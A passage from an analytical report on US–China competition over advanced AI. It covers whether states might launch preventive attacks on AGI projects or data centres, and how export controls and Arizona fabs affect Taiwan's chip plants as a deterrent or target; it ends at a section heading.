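Missile defence faces similar problems. An opponent could get around it with missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, or bombs smuggled into the country in advance. Worry about American missile defence already seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems if AI could brainwash a country's leaders, but he admits he has no good answer to that scenario.

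This argument is most convincing on how certain an attacker would need to be, and less so on timing, because countermeasures can take years to design and build. If AI progress were fast enough, a state might fear a period in which its old forces were vulnerable and its new ones were not ready. China has more cause for this fear because it has hundreds of nuclear warheads, while the United States has thousands. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely even then, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

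If Fearon is right, superintelligence would not meet the second of Katzke and Futerman's conditions, and the main motive for a preventive attack would disappear. If Aschenbrenner is right, the motive is real, but the attacker would have to strike before the rival's project succeeded, when it would still face the rival's nuclear weapons and could not yet count on AI to stop them. Nuclear deterrence would therefore discourage an attack in either case.

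It would do less to protect places outside the two countries' own territory. Fearon expects that better AI-driven targeting could help a state seize some territory, as in a Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Even in conventional war, however, the advantage of being first may be small. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that opponents adapt in ways that would deny even a perfect intelligence easy victories. AGI would also meet many of the obstacles that already make it hard for one great power to defeat another decisively.

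### RAND's study of preventive attack

RAND has examined the question most directly. Burdette and Demelash published a working paper in 2025, and RAND released the final study later that year as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The working paper defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. It examines how rapid progress towards AGI would affect international stability, and does not try to predict whether or when AGI will arrive.

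Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the final study at length in a newsletter. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, it identifies four main variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- how much those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

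The first three closely match the bargaining model of war, in which a declining state weighs the losses it expects from its decline against an attack's chance of success and the losses the attack would probably bring. The fourth concerns the rival's intentions. A state that expects life beside a stronger rival to be tolerable has little reason to attack, however large the shift in power.

The study finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up.

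RAND applied the framework to three scenarios for preventive military action. In both versions of the study, it concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to act to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This comparison covers preventive wars in the working paper, but preventive attacks, which need not lead to war, in the final version.

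The bargaining model suggests some reasons for the difference. A state that already has AGI knows from experience what the technology can do, while one that fears a rival's future AGI has to guess. The state with AGI may also be stronger when it attacks, and its rival does not yet have the same capabilities for defence. A state that is behind would have to attack a rival that might already be pulling ahead.

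Katzke and Futerman mainly fear that China would attack an American project. But RAND's comparison suggests that if the United States built AGI first, the greater danger would be an American attack on China to stop it from catching up.

"Low" is a judgement based on the framework and scenarios, because no state has faced this choice and so there is no frequency to measure. The history of nuclear programmes broadly supports it. Preventive attacks were rare even when a weapon seemed near, and nearly all the states attacked had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have them. But a government that expected superintelligence to leave it permanently subjugated might accept risks that no nuclear programme had seemed to justify.

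Governments can also influence the second and third variables. The RAND study recommends dispersed, well-protected data centres with spare capacity, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. An attacker would then have to hit more targets and could expect to gain less.

### Leaders' beliefs about AGI

All four variables depend on leaders' expectations, which may be wrong. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what the technology can do. A disarming first strike may be impossible, but a government could still attack if it thinks its rival will soon be capable of one. Fearon's technical argument therefore reduces the danger only if political leaders know about it and accept it. Kennedy's early alarm about a Chinese bomb shows that a leader's fears can go far beyond what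 analysis supports.

Clark warns that explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become, though it seems sensible, could also make them more willing to attack. Rendall and colleagues see the same trade-off in leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such leaders are unlikely to start a war over it, but they may also ignore the danger of losing control of it.

Uncertainty about what AGI will do could make war more or less likely. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, it could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong. It could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and timing of the danger remain unclear.

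For now, beliefs in both capitals seem to reduce the risk of such an attack. Mazarr observes that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities. But unlike Silicon Valley, China's AI community does not treat AGI as its central goal, and it may never do so.

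These beliefs could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could clearly see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Leaders would see no such clear sign if AI advanced slowly and unevenly. Mazarr expects this kind of advance, with many small steps that reach different fields at different times.

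### How people choose in exercises

No government has faced this decision, so researchers have asked people to act it out. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Participants work out what a crisis means for the United States, consider options from their staffs and recommend a course of action.

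*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for government support after crossing a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

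Participants first had to decide whether to believe the technical claims that China could build AGI in a year and that the American company had already done so. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. Many of their proposals were domestic, such as increasing investment, loosening energy rules and giving AI companies access to government data.

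Participants' willingness to take risks depended on their view of AGI. Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. The more seriously they took this advantage, the more seriously they considered options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who put safety first were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

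Military action comes up more directly in Intelligence Rising, a game that typically has four teams playing governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments sometimes use force when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying AI that would transform the world. The game's developers say this concern has grown. They have also found that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it, and make the situation less stable.

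Neither exercise can show how likely an attack is, because the designers choose the crisis and often the available moves, and the players do not have to live with the results of a war. Players in an American exercise also cannot show how China's leaders would react to the same news. The exercises are more useful for identifying the judgements that drive a decision. In Two Moonshots, people facing the same events recommended different policies because they disagreed about what AGI was and how long its advantages would last, which supports RAND's emphasis on leaders' beliefs.

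### Data centres as targets

The CNAS study divides the path to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of achieving it, only one has it, and both have it. The phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders cannot observe it. Katzke and Futerman's argument applies mainly when one country is on the verge of achieving AGI. The case RAND considers relatively more likely, an attack to keep a monopoly, applies when only one country has it.

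Stokes thinks that China could make a surprise breakthrough and approach or achieve AGI before the United States, and that Washington should then consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes could be preventive, launched before China had AGI. American agencies would have to decide which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of escalation.

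CNAS recommends that American officials run a scenario exercise to learn when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, but it does not recommend an attack. It also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence at a reasonable cost. That would normally take time, which weakens the case for an immediate strike.

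CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft would carry less risk of war than bombing, and it would give the United States the technology instead of just delaying China. Bombing can destroy the chips that run a rival's AGI model, but copies of the model may survive elsewhere. The attacker would therefore have to destroy much of the rival's computing capacity and keep the rival from rebuilding it.

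In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The strikes show that a government may treat an American company's computing sites as military targets, even outside the United States. They are much weaker evidence that a state would start a war to stop an AI programme, because Iran was already in a conflict and neither of the countries it hit has nuclear weapons.

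An attack on data centres in Virginia or Texas would be far graver, because it would hit the territory of a nuclear power. A state that wanted to slow American AI without striking the United States might consider attacking Taiwan's chip plants.

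## Taiwan's chip plants as a deterrent and as a target

For most of the past 25 years, writers on Taiwan described its chip plants as a reason for China to leave the island alone. American export controls have led some analysts to the opposite view. They argue that if China cannot buy the best chips, it loses less when the plants stop and may gain from stopping them.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularized the phrase "silicon shield" in a September 2000 opinion article for the International Herald Tribune and used it as a book title the next year. Taiwan was already a leading producer of computers and their parts, and Addison compared its position to that of the Gulf states, whose oil the United States had gone to war to protect in 1991. The idea became more convincing as TSMC pulled ahead of its competitors. By the early 2020s, TSMC made over 90 percent of the most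 advanced generation of chips, and Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, was using the phrase herself. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes how Taiwan is now counting on drone swarms as well as chips to deter Beijing.

The argument that Taiwan's chip plants deter an attack combines two claims: that China would not destroy something it needs, and that other countries would defend something they need. Either could be true without the other. If China stopped using Taiwanese chips, it would have less to lose from a war, but the United States would have the same reason to prevent one. The first claim depends on how much a halt in production would hurt China, and the second depends mainly on whether the United States would defend Taiwan.

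That harm used to be very large. In 2021 China imported over $100 billion worth of chips from Taiwan, and its factories built many of them into phones and computers for export. A war would have cut one of China's main industries off from its most important components.

Still, the absence of a Chinese attack is poor evidence that chips are the reason. An invasion would also bring military losses, sanctions and a collapse in shipping, and outsiders cannot tell how much the chips add to deterrence. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, doubts that the shield exists, because he thinks Beijing does not weigh losses the way people in democracies expect. The shield also does little against limited coercion, because China can hold drills or inspect a few ships without stopping the plants.

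### How export controls could reverse the effect

In October 2022 the United States began to block sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making them. The controls reach TSMC because its plants use American technology. They reduce what China would lose if Taiwanese production stopped, since it no longer receives the best chips made there. The American AI industry would lose more with each passing year, because it keeps buying more of these chips.

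To separate these effects, let C be China's loss if the plants stop, U the American loss, and k the value Beijing places on each unit of American loss. China's net gain from stopping the plants is then kU − C, ignoring all other losses from a war. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Illustrative case | U | C | k | Net gain to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before export controls | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | −4 |
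| After export controls | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | +1 |
| After export controls, but Beijing sees no gain in American losses | 10 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

A fall in C alone weakens the shield, because China then has less to lose. The plants become a target only if k is also well above zero, meaning that Beijing sees AI as a contest in which American losses are Chinese gains. Even then, a positive result in the last column is far from a reason for war, because the other losses from a war would be much greater than that gain.

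C has also fallen less than the table shows. Until November 2026 the controls on Taiwanese production targeted AI chips, and China kept buying Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and household electronics. Those industries matter less to the AI competition but employ far more people.

### The case that the shield has become a target

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) describe the reversal most fully in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. Aidan Powers-Riggs works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Sam Bresnick works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

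Beijing has tolerated Taiwan's separate status partly because it expected the United States to intervene in a war and partly because it hoped the Taiwanese would eventually accept unification. Both reasons have weakened. Taiwanese voters increasingly reject unification, China's armed forces have grown much stronger, and many people doubt that the United States would fight.

The AI contest could give China a new motive to disrupt Taiwan's chip production. Many American officials believe that AGI may arrive within a few years and that the first country to have it could gain a decisive advantage. They have tried to slow China by denying it chips, with some success. In 2024 the head of Huawei's cloud business admitted that China had limited computing power, and DeepSeek later had to delay a model for lack of it. But the American advantage depends on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. If Chinese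 leaders decided that the United States was close to a breakthrough they could not match, they too might try to slow their rival by cutting off its chips.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see China's 2025 export controls on rare earth metals and magnets as a sign that Beijing is becoming more willing to disrupt American supply chains. That leverage may shrink as other countries find new suppliers. An attack on Taiwan could seem like a way to both bring the island under Beijing's control and remove the American advantage in chips.

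They caution that Taiwan is "fundamentally a political issue for China" and that politics would count for more than AI in any decision. They also point to China's fragile economy and to doubts about its armed forces, which have had corruption scandals and lack combat experience. Chinese leaders may also think that talk of AGI is overblown, since they seem more interested in using AI in robots and factories. The argument is therefore that the danger would rise if Beijing came to believe that it was falling irrevocably behind.

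Events since August 2025 have given Beijing only mixed reasons to believe that. Released Chinese models trail American ones by months, which hardly looks like an irrevocable defeat, though the gap may be growing, partly because of the controls. American rhetoric has also become more dramatic. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the export rules, announced new ones in November, it called the restricted products "super intelligence" chips (BIS 2026). Taken literally, that name would give a Chinese official more reason for alarm than the performance of current models does.

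### The closing window

The most distinctive part of the argument is that a government wanting to harm the United States by stopping chip production in Taiwan would do better to act early. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in early 2025 and has committed over $100 billion to more American plants, packaging and research. As these come into use, stopping production in Taiwan would do less harm to the United States. In August 2025, chips from Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought meaningful American independence from Taiwan was unlikely before 2030.

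Several political dates fall inside that period. Xi has ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and a Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

This differs from the usual logic of preventive war, in which a state attacks because its own strength is about to decline. China's armed forces may keep improving while Taiwan's chip plants become less valuable as a target. Waiting would reduce what China could gain by cutting off America's supply of chips, but it could raise the chance that an invasion succeeds.

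Waiting would also change China's own losses. In the illustrative numbers above, if new American plants cut U from 10 to 4 while C stays at 4, China's net gain falls from 1 to −2 and the window closes. If China instead builds its own supply first, so that C falls to 1 while U stays at 10, the net gain rises to 4, the window opens wider, and Beijing has no reason to hurry. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns about what would happen if China became independent of Taiwan's plants significantly faster than the United States did.

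Progress in Arizona therefore matters a great deal, but forecasts of it conflict. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50 percent of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new plants can make a meaningful difference before the AI contest reaches a decisive stage, because labour and water are short and AI models are developing so quickly. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in the AI supply chain was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, as Fan (2026) reports in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*.

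If these sceptics are right, the window will close slowly, and Beijing will be under little pressure to act in any single year before it closes. Advances in AI could still create a deadline. A Chinese government that expected an American company to reach superintelligence in 2028 would not care how many plants Arizona would have in 2032. The closing-window argument is strongest if Beijing expects AI to be decisive, but only after the American plants are ready. Evidence that Chinese leaders hold both beliefs is hard to find.

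### Could China capture the plants and use them?

China's simplest motive for an attack would be to take over the plants and run them itself. Some Chinese commentators have suggested doing so. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a Chinese government-linked research centre, said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those against Russia.

An invader would get limited use from the buildings and machines alone. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the plants inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. ASML helps maintain the extreme ultraviolet machines and makes their spare parts. American and Japanese companies supply many of the other tools. Japanese firms also make much of the light-sensitive coating used to print patterns on wafers, which has a limited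 shelf life. Chip designers rely on American software to turn a circuit into a layout that a plant can print.

Foreign governments would almost certainly ban all of these exports after an invasion. The plants also need reliable electricity and very pure water, which fighting could interrupt. Some of TSMC's engineers would flee or refuse to work, and those who stayed could not easily replace the foreign specialists. Nvidia and Apple would not send their designs to plants under Chinese military control.

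China would still gain something from capturing the plants. It could study the machines, take finished chips from the warehouses and pressure engineers to share what they know. It already has many chip engineers and its own toolmaking industry, so over several years it might get some of the older production lines running again. But capturing the plants would be a poor reason to invade, because a government that wanted more chips could spend the cost of an invasion on its own industry instead.

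### Proposals to disable the plants

In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. They doubted that the United States could still deter China by promising to defeat an invasion, so they wanted to make conquest unrewarding. An automatic mechanism could destroy the plants once an invasion was confirmed, so Beijing could not hope that anyone would hesitate. They also proposed evacuating skilled engineers and giving them refuge abroad.

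American politicians took up the idea in 2023. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, said the United States and its allies would never let the plants fall into Chinese hands. Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, mentioned a threat to blow up TSMC as one idea under discussion, and later said he was not promoting it. Taiwan's defence minister replied that the island's armed forces would not tolerate such an attack.

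Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had told Dutch officials it could remotely shut down its machines in Taiwan. A shutdown would disable the plants with far less damage than bombing, and Taiwan could recover from it if an invasion failed.

Taiwanese officials have several reasons to dislike plans to demolish the chip plants. The plants are the centre of the island's economy, and a friendly country that threatens to destroy them seems to care more about chips than about Taiwan's people. Planning to evacuate engineers could look like preparation for defeat. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, argued in 2022 that demolition was also unnecessary, because TSMC could not produce chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's.

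A mechanism to destroy the plants automatically would be dangerous in a crisis. War over Taiwan could begin with something short of an invasion, and it might be unclear for days whether an invasion was coming. Destroying the plants too early would ruin Taiwan and remove a reason for China to stop.

The threat to destroy the plants would also fail to deter a government with motives other than seizing them. If Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons, losing the plants would be only one more loss from the war. If it wants to deny advanced chips to the United States, destroying the plants would achieve that. Threatening to shut the plants down remotely has the same weakness, though a shutdown would be easier to reverse.

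### Could China attack to deny the chips to the United States?

China could stop the plants' production much more easily than it could capture them and keep them running. Without landing troops, it could hit the plants with missiles, cut their electricity or block deliveries of fuel and materials. Even a short power loss can ruin wafers partway through months of processing.

However, an attack only for this purpose would be a strange choice. China would suffer much of the damage of a war, including a possible American response, without gaining control of Taiwan. It would also wreck the economy of an island it claims as its own and turn the surviving population against it. American companies would keep the chips they already had, so the attack would slow the growth of American compute without removing the existing lead. The US government would also have a strong reason to rebuild the plants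 elsewhere, whatever the cost.

This is why Powers-Riggs and Bresnick combine denial with unification. In their account, the harm to American AI would be an extra benefit of a war that Beijing already had other reasons to want. That benefit might affect a close decision, especially about when to act, but it would probably not persuade a government that had otherwise decided to wait.

An invasion of Taiwan would not by itself show that AI had caused it, because almost any invasion would stop the chip plants, whether or not China cared about AI. Better evidence would come from Chinese planning documents or from an attack that deliberately targeted the plants. Covert sabotage of the plants would be another sign, since it would cut off the supply of chips without bringing Taiwan under Chinese control.

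### Could the plants give China leverage?

China could also use the plants as leverage in a blockade. If Chinese ships controlled traffic to Taiwan, Beijing could let some cargoes through and stop others. It could offer to let chips reach the United States if Washington stopped selling arms to Taiwan or loosened export controls. China used rare earths similarly in 2025, when it restricted supplies that American industry needed.

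China could use the plants as leverage only if they kept running, so it would want to avoid damaging them and would need to let in enough fuel and materials. It could also increase or reduce the pressure without landing troops. This approach therefore fits a quarantine or a partial blockade far better than an invasion.

A blockade would also put pressure on China, though. Its factories would lose Taiwanese chips, and the United States could respond by cutting off tools, software or access to American markets. Chips are also small and valuable enough to travel by air, so China would have to control flights as well as ships. Large stocks of chips would let American companies wait for some time, but without them Washington might feel that it had to break the blockade quickly, which could start the war that the blockade was meant to avoid.

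Leverage also makes a peaceful settlement harder. If Taiwan came under Beijing's authority by agreement, foreign suppliers might keep serving its plants, and China would then control the main source of American AI chips. Beijing could promise to keep selling them, but nobody could enforce the promise. Finland had the same fear about the islands Stalin demanded in 1939. The more the United States depends on the plants, the less it can accept an arrangement that puts them under Chinese control, even if Taiwan agrees to it. The AI contest has made this commitment problem worse, and the problem would exist even if Beijing had no interest in chips.

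### China's move away from Taiwanese foundries

China's policy on chips offers some evidence about these motives. In July 2026 its commerce ministry asked companies for their views on the proposed rule against making advanced chips at foreign foundries, which would affect firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is considering export controls on AI technologies*, which relays a Financial Times report, the rule would guarantee SMIC, China's largest foundry, enough orders to pay for its expansion, but Chinese companies would get worse hardware than TSMC could make for them.

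Beijing has not adopted the rule. New Chinese regulations against copied chip designs in August left production at TSMC and Samsung open to Chinese companies, according to *China cracks down on copycat chip designs with new regulations and penalties* (Shilov, 2026). A draft list of export restrictions followed in October, but it is narrower than a ban on using foreign foundries. It would restrict exports of the technology for designing AI chips with stacked or side-by-side parts, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026).

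The fate of this proposal is unclear, but China is relying more on its own chip suppliers. The market research firm TrendForce projects that domestic suppliers will have 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. China also has about half of the world's capacity for making older kinds of chips. The government requires new chip plants to buy half of their equipment from Chinese makers and eventually wants to reach 100 percent, according to The Decoder's *China's semiconductor independence push*. A former employee of a Chinese toolmaker told the site that domestic plants would hardly give Chinese suppliers a chance before the American export controls of 2023.

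The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's move away from Taiwanese suppliers is evidence against the idea that Xi wants to capture Taiwan for its chip plants, because separating China's AI industry from those plants would work against that aim. The argument is persuasive as far as capture goes, since a government that planned to own TSMC soon would have little reason to pay for a weaker substitute.

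But the same policy also weakens the deterrent, because China would not lose the chips it makes at home in a war. The two readings are compatible, since chips can be an unimportant reason to attack and still be a shrinking reason to hold back. The policy is also little evidence of whether China would attack to cut off the American chip supply, because a country planning to do that would first want to secure its own.

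China's domestic chip programmes also do not show that Beijing is preparing for war. A government that only feared more American controls would take the same steps, and the timing fits that explanation well, since the programmes grew as the controls tightened. Many Chinese companies have also been slow to stop using Taiwanese chipmakers voluntarily. Some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's fairly advanced 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), and stopped only because of an American rule.

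### American chip controls in late 2026

American policy on chip exports to China has gone back and forth. After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The United States eased its licensing rules in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Nvidia had made its first shipments by late August but still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). It sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s there in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

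By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a report that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large imports. Several major internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

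Washington then tightened the controls again, with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that companies there will pass them on to China. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

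The change for foundries affects Taiwan most directly. TSMC could previously test a Chinese design's computing power and make the chip if it fell below the American limits. An advanced chip for an affected Chinese customer is now presumed to be restricted. TSMC has told its staff to halt those orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence. These customers can generally use only the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without fast stacked memory or advanced packaging. Morales (2026) warns in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the rule may also affect chips for smartphones, televisions and cars.

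China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and promised to respond, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In June, Taiwan was considering its own curbs on AI chip sales to China to match American policy, although its leaders were uneasy about restricting such a valuable industry, as The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported. The curbs would cover all customers in mainland China and were part of trade talks with Washington, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026).

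### Would looser controls restore the deterrent?

The H200 episode suggests that it would be hard to give China more to lose by selling it more chips. Washington permitted the sales, but Beijing held most of the chips at the border because it did not want to depend on them. Chinese leaders also have little reason to trust an offer of access, since no president can bind the next one and the United States loosened its controls in January and tightened them in November.

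Foundry services make China more lastingly dependent on Taiwan than sales of finished chips do. An AI chip keeps working for years after delivery, so a large purchase gives China a stock that it can use during a war. But a company that designs its processor for TSMC's process needs TSMC for every new batch, and moving the design to another foundry can take a year or more. The November rule cut these foundry services.

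Looser controls might also reduce the danger by making Beijing less afraid of falling permanently behind. In the arithmetic above, this would lower k, the value that Beijing places on American losses. But looser controls would also give Chinese developers and China's armed forces more compute, and would shrink the American lead. People who think this lead keeps the peace would expect a smaller one to increase the risk of war.

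The United States could preserve some of the deterrent by quickly licensing Taiwanese production of ordinary Chinese phone and car chips. China's large consumer industries would still depend on peace in the strait, and the sales would add little to its AI. Beijing might still move that production home, but it would have less reason to hurry.

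## What losing Taiwan's chip plants would do to each side's AI

Stopping Taiwan's chip plants would put the United States and China on an equal footing in AI only if the United States lost its lead in compute as a result. Taiwan's share of world chip production is not enough to predict whether that would happen, because American companies would keep the chips they already have, TSMC's Arizona plant could keep running, and China would continue making its own chips.

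### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from 62 to 92 percent, largely because they measure different things. The 92 percent figure, the oldest, is Taiwan's share of manufacturing capacity for the most complex logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) in 2022, when the American share was zero. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, takes it from a US International Trade Commission working paper. Bloomberg Economics (2026) uses 2024 capacity data and gives Taiwan 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones.

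WireScreen, which sells supply-chain data, estimates that Taiwan made about 90 percent of leading-edge AI chips in 2025, South Korea 6 percent, the United States 3 percent and China 1 percent. These are a vendor's rounded numbers, but they are consistent with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's AI chips) all being TSMC customers.

TSMC's packaging is also concentrated in Taiwan, where the company has advanced packaging plants in six places. 赵 reported in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that TSMC's main AI packaging lines have run at full capacity since 2024, with orders reaching into 2027.

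### What Arizona could replace

On 4 December 2026, TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona plant, part of a $265 billion plan. President Trump, who attended, put the total at $365 billion, but the company stood by its own figure (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*).

Most of TSMC's Arizona expansion is years away from making chips. The first plant, which uses a 4-nanometre process, is increasing production and already contributes to profits. TSMC planned to move equipment into the second plant in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and by July it had begun preparing the site for the fourth (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the fifth plant has no public production date, and the second should reach volume production of 3-nanometre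 chips in the second half of 2027. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives the third quarter for the 3-nanometre chips.

The American share of 3 percent understates what the first plant could do in an emergency, because much of its output goes into Apple products. The plant supplies Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If the average Apple chip covers 100 square millimetres (an assumption), those chips use 10,000 square metres of silicon. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, each with two pieces of silicon of roughly 800 square millimetres, so it needs slightly less, about 9,400 square metres.

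If the US government took over Apple's production lines, the Arizona plant might print processors at roughly Nvidia's present volume. The actual number would be lower because defects ruin a larger share of large chips. The plant would also be limited to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, since the newer Rubin needs a 3-nanometre process.

Packaging would be the harder problem. In 2025, processors made in Arizona were still sent to Taiwan to be packaged. TSMC has since signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor and plans two packaging plants in Arizona, but in July 2026 it was still applying for a permit to build the first. Until those plants open, American companies would depend on whatever packaging Intel and South Korean firms could provide, and much of that capacity would have to be adapted to TSMC's designs.

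### Where the 4 percent estimate for Huawei comes from

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for preserving the American lead, cites an estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4 percent of the total computing performance of Nvidia's, falling to 2 percent in 2027. The estimate comes from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire compared the companies' published plans and multiplied each chip's performance by the number he expected each company to make.

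Anthropic's summary leaves out that 4 percent was McGuire's high case. That case assumes Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in his median case. In the median case, Huawei's figure is under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

Epoch AI reached a similar number in September 2026 with a different method, estimating how many chips Huawei could equip with memory. It measures output in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of that of the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. Huawei's total is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the high end of the uncertainty range.

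Huawei may struggle to repeat even this. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use fast stacked memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese firms can supply, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese stacked memory, it would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia might make nearly 100 million.

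Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives an even lower estimate, putting Huawei's newest chips at less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. But that estimate covers only Huawei. Chinese companies together delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, about twice Epoch AI's figure for Huawei that year.

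Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, a consultancy report, gives the most optimistic forecast for China, that its AI processors will break free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028. It cites Huawei's AI chip revenue, which it puts at $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $7.5 billion for all of 2025 that the Financial Times reported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Revenue is also a poor guide to compute when buyers have few alternatives.

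A reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk made a better objection, that a chip count leaves out Huawei's skill at linking chips together. One Huawei system joins 384 processors so that they work almost as a single machine. This can help Chinese developers get more out of the chips they have, but it doesn't give them more chips. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei's less mature software currently makes its hardware perform worse in practice than the specifications suggest.

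### Installed chips and new supply

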